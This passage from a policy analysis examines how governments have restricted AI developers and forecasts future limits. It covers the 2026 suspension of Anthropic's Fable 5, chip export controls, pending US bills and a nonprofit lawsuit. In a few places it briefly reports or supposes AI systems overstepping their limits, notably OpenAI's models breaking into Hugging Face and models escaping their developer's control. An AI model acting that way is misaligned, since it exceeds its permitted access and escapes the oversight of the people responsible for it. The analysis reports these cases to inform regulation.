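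| Chinese approval of Baidu's Ernie Bot | 16 March 2023 | 31 August 2023 | 168 | Invited users only | None |
| US controls on chip sales to China | October 2022 | Partly relaxed in 2025 | Over 1,500 | None directly | Less computing power for Chinese developers |

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5, its new public model, and Mythos 5, the more capable system behind it. The order relied on export controls, under which giving a foreigner access to technology can count as an export even inside the United States, so it also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that it had to shut off both models for everyone to be sure of complying. Its other models stayed available.

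Anthropic and the administration disagree about the danger. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government had apparently learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company said the demonstration Anthropic saw had found only minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. The administration says Amazon raised the problem and Anthropic did not take it seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

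The Commerce Department let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted all the restrictions four days later. In return, Anthropic promised to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on procedures for future models, and report malicious use, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (Kanchwala) reports that Anthropic also added a filter to block attempts to exploit software flaws. The department can reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic breaks its promises or circumstances change.

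The case shows that governments can limit more than the features of AI products. It is weaker evidence about limits imposed after businesses rely on a product, because Anthropic had released Fable 5 widely only that week and few businesses could have come to depend on it. A similar order against a model that millions of companies had used for a year would cause much more disruption and resistance.

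It also shows why a fast order may not last. The government needed no new law, no finding of wrongdoing and no court's approval, so it could act in a day and reverse its decision in under three weeks. Anthropic objected to the process. In ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), the company says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a clear and fair procedure set by statute. Some European lawmakers called the order a "kill switch" and concluded that Europe needed its own AI.

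OpenAI's delay of GPT-5.6 was formally voluntary. Earlier that month, Trump had signed an executive order inviting developers to give the government up to 30 days with their most advanced models before release. OpenAI then held the model back at the government's request. *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that officials would be "approving access customer by customer". The Commerce Department tested the model and cleared it on 8 July, according to *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* (Stan, 2026). The request came two weeks after a government order had led Anthropic to shut off two models for all its customers, so OpenAI had good reason not to treat it as optional.

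### Chinese licences and American chips

Since August 2023, China has required government approval for generative AI services that could influence public opinion. A developer must submit a security assessment and register its algorithm before offering the service to the public. The rules took effect 126 days after the first draft, faster than any Western law described here. Baidu launched Ernie Bot to invited users in March 2023 and opened it to everyone 168 days later, on the day it announced approval. By the end of 2024, the authorities had registered 302 services.

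This standing limit on deployment covers every leading Chinese developer. But China imposed it before the industry had much revenue, so it is weak evidence of how an established industry would respond. The rules also exempt research and development that a company does not offer to the public, so a Chinese developer can train a model without this licence and seek approval only when it wants to offer the model to customers.

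American chip controls come closest to limiting training. Developers need large numbers of the most advanced AI chips to train big models, and the US has restricted sales of these chips to China since October 2022. Liang Wenfeng, who founded the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the chip restrictions were a bigger problem for the company than money. But DeepSeek trained a leading model on weaker chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the first version of the rules.

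An established company can also win back a profitable practice, as Nvidia did under the export controls. In April 2025 the US required a licence for the H20, another chip Nvidia had made for China, and Nvidia recorded a $4.5 billion charge. By July, after its chief executive lobbied Trump, the government had agreed to allow sales again. In December Trump said that Nvidia could also sell China a more powerful chip if the US government received 25% of the revenue.

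### Whether anyone has stopped a training run

No regulator is publicly known to have stopped a company from training a leading model. Chip controls made training harder for Chinese developers but left them free to use whatever chips they had. Meta had to wait almost a year to use one source of data and kept training models on other data in the meantime. The FTC issued its deletion orders after training had finished, and none covered a leading model.

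Part of the reason is legal. The powers Cornelißen lists let the Commission keep a model off the European market but not order a halt to training. SB 53 requires reports and published plans, and New York's leaders agreed to drop the RAISE Act's ban on risky releases. The US order on Fable 5 relied on export rules, which apply when someone outside the company, or a foreigner inside it, gets access.

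Regulators can also see a release more easily than a training run. Customers and rivals can test a public model, as Amazon apparently did with Fable 5, but a company trains its next model in private. California's quarterly summaries are a partial exception because they cover models that developers use internally before any customer sees them. The state can learn about a risk from these summaries, but they don't give it the power to stop the work.

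## Forecasting new limits on AI developers

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge of the University of Aston described a dilemma for anyone who wants to control a new technology: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen." By the time a technology is clearly doing harm, companies and customers depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

The FTC faced both halves of the Collingridge dilemma with Instagram. Few people saw a threat to competition when the FTC let Facebook buy Instagram, and by the time the agency's case reached trial, the market had changed too much for it to win.

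AI fits the second half of the dilemma better than the first, because the possible harms are already known. Researchers and developers have warned for years about models that help criminals or escape human control. But legislators can't tell from a general warning which model to restrict or when, and people who take the warnings seriously still disagree about the size of the risk.

### Why AI may be harder to restrict

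AI changes faster than governments act. Dario Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive. The evaluator METR measures AI progress by the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model can complete half the time. In November 2026 it reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. The table converts some official timescales into doublings:

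| Process | Length | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| US order on Anthropic's Fable 5 | 18 days | 0.2 |
| First breach findings under the Digital Markets Act, from formal opening | 13 months | 3.6 |
| Average EU prohibition, from the later starting point | 45 months | 12.5 |
| EU AI Act, from proposal to enforcement powers | 63 months | 17.5 |
| Median EU prohibition for abuse of dominance | 5.57 years | 18.6 |

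This is an illustration, not a prediction. Eighteen and a half doublings from METR's current figure of about 27 hours would reach tasks that take one person more than 5,000 working years, far beyond anything METR could measure. At the seven-month doubling time METR estimated for 2019 to early 2025, the same case would span fewer than ten doublings.

METR's measure also covers mostly software tasks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found an acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and cautions that other abilities may not have sped up as much. A rule also doesn't go out of date every time METR's measure doubles. A duty to test each new model before release, for example, still applies to the next model. Rapid progress undermines case-by-case orders most, because they can arrive after the company has replaced the product.

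Investment in data centres is another obstacle. Technology companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on them, and many suppliers, lenders and shareholders would lose money if a limit cut the return. Judge Mehta let Google keep paying to be the default search engine partly to protect the partners it paid. But under a limit on training, companies could still use their data centres to run existing models, so the losses would fall mainly on investors who had paid for faster growth.

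Armed forces and businesses also increasingly rely on AI, which makes officials reluctant to switch it off. This protects models already in use more than untrained ones, which nobody depends on yet. Legislators can exempt military uses too, as the EU did in its AI Act. A government that buys a company's models also has some leverage over it.

The most common political objection to limits is that China would overtake the US. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first. But rivals do sometimes agree on limits. The US and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere in 1963, during the Cold War, and Amodei notes that the White House has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Training runs are harder to detect from abroad than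 atmospheric tests were, so an AI treaty would need better ways to check compliance.

Open-weight models are the hardest to recall because anyone can download and run them. A government can order a developer to stop offering one but can't collect the copies already downloaded. It could still restrict the next model, since training a leading one takes a large supply of advanced chips. But if open models trail the best closed ones by only a few months, restricting only the leading companies for longer than that would erase their lead without keeping others from getting the same capability.

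### Why AI may be easier to restrict

Only a handful of companies can train the most capable models. Most of them rely on chips designed by Nvidia and made in Taiwan by TSMC, which needs machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. A regulator could therefore restrict much of the industry by controlling a few suppliers. This approach is limited because developers keep learning to build capable models with less computing power, as DeepSeek did under the American chip controls. A company in such a central position also has a lot of political influence, as Nvidia showed when it won back permission to sell chips in China.

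Public concern about AI has grown, and voters in the November 2026 midterm elections gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress from January. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), public policy professor Shobita Parthasarathy said voters had sent a message that they were "unhappy about AI". But public concern does not always produce a law. Many Americans were angry with Facebook after the 2018 Cambridge Analytica scandal, and Congress has still not passed a general privacy law.

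AI is most unusual in that company leaders ask for rules, whereas IBM, Microsoft and Google did not seek the suits against them. But this support can fade once a bill has details. Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed a federal licensing agency to the Senate in May 2023, and two years later told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. Mark Zuckerberg called for new internet rules in 2019, and Meta later fought many of the rules that followed. A company may also prefer a weak law that it helped write to a strong one written without its help.

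Support from a few leaders still matters because it divides the industry and gives legislators technical help. It makes testing and reporting duties more likely, but it is weaker evidence about a forecast that assumes developers will resist.

### Ozone and the 737 MAX

The reference class could also include cases outside big technology. Governments have made chemical companies give up a whole family of products and made airlines ground a popular aircraft, and both took less time than many antitrust suits.

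In June 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. Manufacturers disputed this. The US banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but companies kept selling the gases for other uses. In May 1985, British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, which at first required them only to halve CFC production. They later tightened it twice, requiring rich countries to end nearly all production by January 1996 and developing countries by 2010.

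Rich countries stopped producing CFCs 8.3 years after the treaty and 21.5 years after the first scientific warning. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out and paid poorer countries to switch. DuPont, the largest producer, backed international limits in 1986 and promised in March 1988 to stop making CFCs. CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue, and it could sell some of the replacements.

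Regulators acted much faster in the Boeing case. Two 737 MAX crashes, off Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killed 346 people. China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash, and the EU followed on 12 March. The US grounded it on 13 March, even though Boeing's chief executive had assured President Trump that the plane was safe. American airlines could not fly it again until November 2020, 20 months later. The grounding cost Boeing more than $20 billion.

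US regulators could have acted earlier. After the first crash, their analysts estimated that the aircraft could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed it, but the regulators let it keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The second crash happened three months after the estimate.

| | CFCs | Boeing 737 MAX | Leading AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company stood to lose | About 2% of DuPont's revenue | Deliveries of Boeing's best-selling aircraft | Most of the business at OpenAI and Anthropic |
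| Evidence of harm | Measured loss of ozone | Two similar crashes in five months | Break-ins and other incidents, with larger risks in dispute |
| Replacement | Other chemicals | Other aircraft | Older or weaker models |
| Permission before sale | Not needed at first | Safety certificate | Not generally needed in the US or EU |
| Checking compliance | Air samples | Flights are visible | Releases are visible, training mostly isn't |

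AI shares some of these conditions. It has few leading producers, and customers could use an older model for many tasks. But it has no cheap replacement like the one for CFCs, because a company that gives up its most capable model loses its lead over rivals. AI could also give a country a military advantage, which CFCs did not.

The grounding of the 737 MAX is the better comparison for an emergency. Aviation authorities could ground the plane in days because no airliner may fly without a certificate, so they only had to withdraw permission. The US government got a similar result with Fable 5 through export controls, but a shutdown of many months would probably need a firmer legal basis and clearer evidence of harm. Boeing also continued to develop other aircraft during the grounding, so even this case resembles a ban on one AI model more than a limit on training.

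Both examples are famous successes, but a fair reference class would also include failures. Doctors warned about lead in petrol in the 1920s. The US finished removing it from fuel for road cars in 1996, and the last country stopped selling leaded petrol for them in 2021.

### Proposals pending in late 2026

The main AI safety bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which a bipartisan group introduced in July 2026. According to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, 2026), the bill would require large developers to manage risks, report incidents and submit to independent audits, with duties that depend on a developer's size. It would also replace state rules on catastrophic risk with one national standard.

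The bill's override of state law has been disputed since the first draft in June, when the bill was part of a broader package called the Great American AI Act. The package would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. Industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought it did too little about dangerous AI. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the revised bill still overrides state safeguards and gives whistleblowers no way to report violations.

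After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Suhas Subramanyam, one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, sought a committee vote in September and new language in the bill on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). If the FRONTIER Act hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January, it will expire and sponsors will have to introduce it again.

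Anthropic had meanwhile written its own bill, which Politico published in October. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block the model, and no other agency could suspend one.

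*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that this could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under current law. The court would have to consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft doesn't require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Outside evaluators could also certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects that they would then compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. Hashim considers the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on AI that automates AI research.

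Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft turned existing ideas into legal language for a few congressional offices and left out some that Anthropic supports. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that this reply is inadequate, because a company that circulates a bill is telling legislators what it would accept. Anthropic's caution is understandable, since the government had shut down Fable 5 without a hearing four months earlier. The leaked draft would have required officials to get a court order first, and the flaws that Anthropic described in that case would have fallen well short of the threshold.

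On 30 November Amodei proposed stronger limits. According to Stanton's article in Newsweek, developers would have to assess the risks whenever they started training a frontier model or using one internally, submit models to mandatory testing, and give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. The government could block releases and internal training that posed an unacceptable risk. The proposals also include a waiting period before a much stronger model may help build its successors, and a law to moderate the pace of progress across the industry.

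A power to block training and a mandatory wait would both be core limits, and Anthropic has imposed short delays on itself. It waits 14 days after training a model before using that model for research that would improve later ones, and it postponed training its next model from November to January. These steps show that a short delay is possible for one company, but they aren't evidence that a rival would accept one.

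*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" for the outline outside Anthropic so far. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company is shaping the rules to suit itself. A waiting period for a "significantly" more capable model would also be difficult to put into practice, because it needs a legal test of capability. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that disputes over such definitions have delayed AI legislation before.

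Other legislators want to go further than the FRONTIER Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, outlines a SAFE AI Act with civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The bipartisan act would also let states adopt stronger rules. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports on a Senate framework for catastrophic risks and a House draft that would make it easier to sue AI developers.

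Any of these bills would probably need Trump's signature, because overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Newsweek that the administration would veto whatever Congress passed. That prediction may be too strong, since *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that Trump has said he is open to more guardrails.

Swenson's report covers a lawsuit seeking the strictest limit, a ban on new models. On 12 November four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying them. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the complaint relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and treats developing superintelligence as an unlawful practice.

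Epic won its order against Apple under the same law, but that order concerned a contract clause, and Apple didn't remove it until 41 months after the suit began. The nonprofits face a harder task. Private plaintiffs under this law have to show that they lost money or property, and California judges can decline cases that would require them to settle complex economic policy. Federal judges refused to make Google sell a browser, and freezing a whole industry would be a much bigger step. The suit is therefore more likely to uncover documents or add political pressure than to halt development.

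### Surveys and prediction markets

Surveys of AI experts are better evidence of what the experts want than of what they expect. For *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance*, Schuett and colleagues sent 92 experts a list of 50 safety practices in spring 2023, and 51 replied. Among respondents, 98% agreed at least somewhat that "AGI labs should commission third-party model audits before deploying powerful models". This suggests that experts would support a testing law, but the survey did not cover whether a government would pass one.

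Experts' forecasts about AI have a mixed record. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI specialists and superforecasters, people with excellent records on other questions. On average, the superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI specialists gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. These were forecasts about technology, and there is little published evidence on how accurately people forecast changes in law. But if people underestimate AI progress, they may also underestimate how soon an incident will force governments to act.

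The exact wording of a question matters a great deal. Consider two hypothetical ones:

- Will the US government block the use of a leading AI model before 2030?
- Will the US government block the use of a leading AI model for at least 90 days before 2030, against the developer's wishes?

The order on Fable 5 would already have settled the first question as yes, but it lasted 18 days and would not count towards the second. A forecaster who quotes a market's price without its rules could be wrong about what traders were betting on.

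Prediction markets can also overprice unlikely events that are years away. Suppose a market prices a three-year ban on training at 5%. A trader who thinks the true chance is zero can buy a "no" share for 95 cents and collect a dollar in three years, a return of about 1.7% a year. A savings account may pay more, so few traders will bother to correct the price. Unless the platform pays interest, a forecaster can therefore learn very little from a price of a few per cent for a distant core limit.

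### A product limit within a year of an order

The three forecasts below start from a count of past cases and adjust it for AI. Each adjustment is a judgement, and readers who disagree with one can change it and redo the calculation. The ranges show how much the forecasts change under other reasonable judgements. They are not statistical confidence intervals.

For the first forecast, an authority has already ordered an AI developer to change one feature, use or data source. The combined record measured time from the complaint or proposal, so this forecast needs a new clock that starts with the order. Twelve orders or binding settlements from that record came before the main change and are at least a year old:

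| Practice | Order or settlement | Months to formal change | Months to working change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T's hold on local lines | January 1982 | 24 | About 58 |
| Microsoft's server protocols | March 2004 | 21 | 43 |
| Google Shopping | June 2017 | 3 | None |
| Google's Android contracts | July 2018 | 3 | None |
| Facebook's face recognition | July 2019 | 2 | 2 |
| YouTube's children's data | September 2019 | 4 | 4 |
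| Apple and Dutch dating apps | August 2021 | 5 | None |
| Apple's payment rules, US | September 2021 | 28 | 44 |
| Meta's personalised ads | December 2022 | 4 | 37, disputed |
| Google's app store rules, US | October 2024 | Just over 12 | 21 |
| iPhone functions | March 2025 | 9 | 9 |
| Google's ad tools, EU | September 2025 | 3 | None |

Eight of the twelve companies (67%) made a formal change within a year, but only three (25%) made a working change. With so few cases, the 95% interval for the 25% figure runs from about 5% to 57%.

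Five AI developers have also received orders or official demands. OpenAI and the photo company Everalbum made effective changes within a year. Meta in Italy and X in India made formal changes that left users or rivals with much the same problem, and Clearview changed nothing.

| Step | Formal change | Working change |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve earlier orders | 67% | 25% |
| Add the five AI cases | 71% | 29% |
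| Leave out Clearview, which has no assets in Europe to seize | 75% | 31% |
| Subtract 5 points because fast results get more news coverage | 70% | 26% |
| Add 10 points to working change because newer orders name features and dates | 70% | 36% |

The forecast is therefore about 70% (range 55–85%) for a formal change within a year of the order, and about 35% (range 20–50%) for a working change. An order to add an age check belongs near the top of each range, and an order that threatens a developer's main source of revenue belongs near the bottom.

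### Enforced testing duties within three years

The EU already requires some developers to test their most powerful models, so this forecast is about enforcement. It comes true if, by 5 December 2029, an authority in the EU or the US has imposed a fine or a binding order on a leading developer, or accepted a binding commitment from one, over the testing of a model. Requests for information don't count.

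Three laws from earlier sections make a small reference class because each puts continuing duties on large technology companies and has applied for at least two years. The French regulator fined Google under the GDPR within eight months of the law taking effect, and the European Commission fined Apple and Meta 13 months after the Digital Markets Act's duties began. The South Korean regulator proposed fines under the app store law but still had not imposed them more than four years after the law passed. Counting fines as successes, the rate is two in three, or 67%. With so few cases, it is safer to apply a standard correction that adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, making the rate three in five, or 60%.

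For the EU, the adjustments are:

- **Staff and method:** subtract 10 points, because the unit that evaluates models is small and the Commission prefers to talk to developers first.
- **Recent incidents:** add 10 points, because the break-in at Hugging Face gives officials a reason to examine testing.
- **Delay:** subtract 5 points, because EU lawmakers have already postponed other parts of the AI Act and the US may press them to weaken more.

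That leaves 55%. The US is a second route. Congress has a 50% chance of passing a testing law by the end of 2028, and the bill would then have a 60% chance of becoming law once it reaches the president, so the chance of enactment is 30%. Companies would still need time to prepare and regulators would need time to build a case, so if the law is enacted, the chance of a testing decision by December 2029 is perhaps 40%. The overall chance of a decision through the US route is therefore 12%.

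*chance of at least one = 1 − (1 − 0.55) × (1 − 0.12) = 0.60*

The forecast is about 60%, with a range of 40–75%. The formula treats the EU and the US as independent, but a serious incident would make both more likely to act, and that overlap lowers the combined figure slightly. The range also allows for developers complying. If every company tested its models well, regulators might have nothing to punish, and the forecast would be wrong even though the law had worked.

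### A core limit within three years

The last forecast is the hardest to base on past cases. It comes true if, by 5 December 2029, the US or the EU has limited which models a leading developer may train or deploy, or how fast, for at least 90 days and despite public opposition from most leading developers. Chinese licensing and controls on chip exports don't count. Another 18-day order is much more likely, but it wouldn't count either.

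In the combined record, 14% of challenged practices had reached a working change within three years. Attempts to break up a company are a closer match to new limits on AI developers, because they threaten a company's core business. Governments sought a breakup in seven of the cases and achieved none within three years. The same correction as before gives an estimate of one in nine, or 11%.

The 11% figure assumes that a government tries to impose a limit. The bills and the nonprofits' lawsuit make a serious attempt plausible, but most current proposals concern testing and emergencies rather than a lasting cap on development. If there is a 50% chance that an attempt starts early enough to finish by 2029, the probability falls from 11% to 5.5%.

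A disaster could bypass the usual process, as the second 737 MAX crash did. There is an estimated 20% chance that, within three years, officials blame an AI model for an event that kills dozens of people or costs billions of dollars. If that happens, the assumed chance that the response includes a lasting core limit is 35%, since governments often answer a disaster with inspections and fines instead. Multiplying the two gives a 7% chance of a lasting core limit by this additional path.

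| Step | Chance |
|---|---|
| Breakups within three years, corrected for the small sample | 11% |
| Multiply by 0.5 for the chance of a serious attempt | 5.5% |
| Combine with a 7% chance of a limit after a disaster | 12% |
| Multiply by 0.8 for military dependence and rivalry with China | 10% |

The forecast probability of new limits on AI developers is about 10%, with a range of 3–20%. It depends most on the chance of a disaster, which is assumed to be 20%. Halving that chance to 10% lowers the forecast to about 7%, and doubling it to 40% raises the forecast to about 15%.

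Developers' support would change the estimate more than any single step in the table. If Congress has a 30% chance of enacting an AI safety law, and a third of such laws would include a core limit that most leading developers accept and that takes effect by 2029, that adds another 10 percentage points. The chance of a core limit, whether or not most leading developers accept it, would then be a little under 20%.
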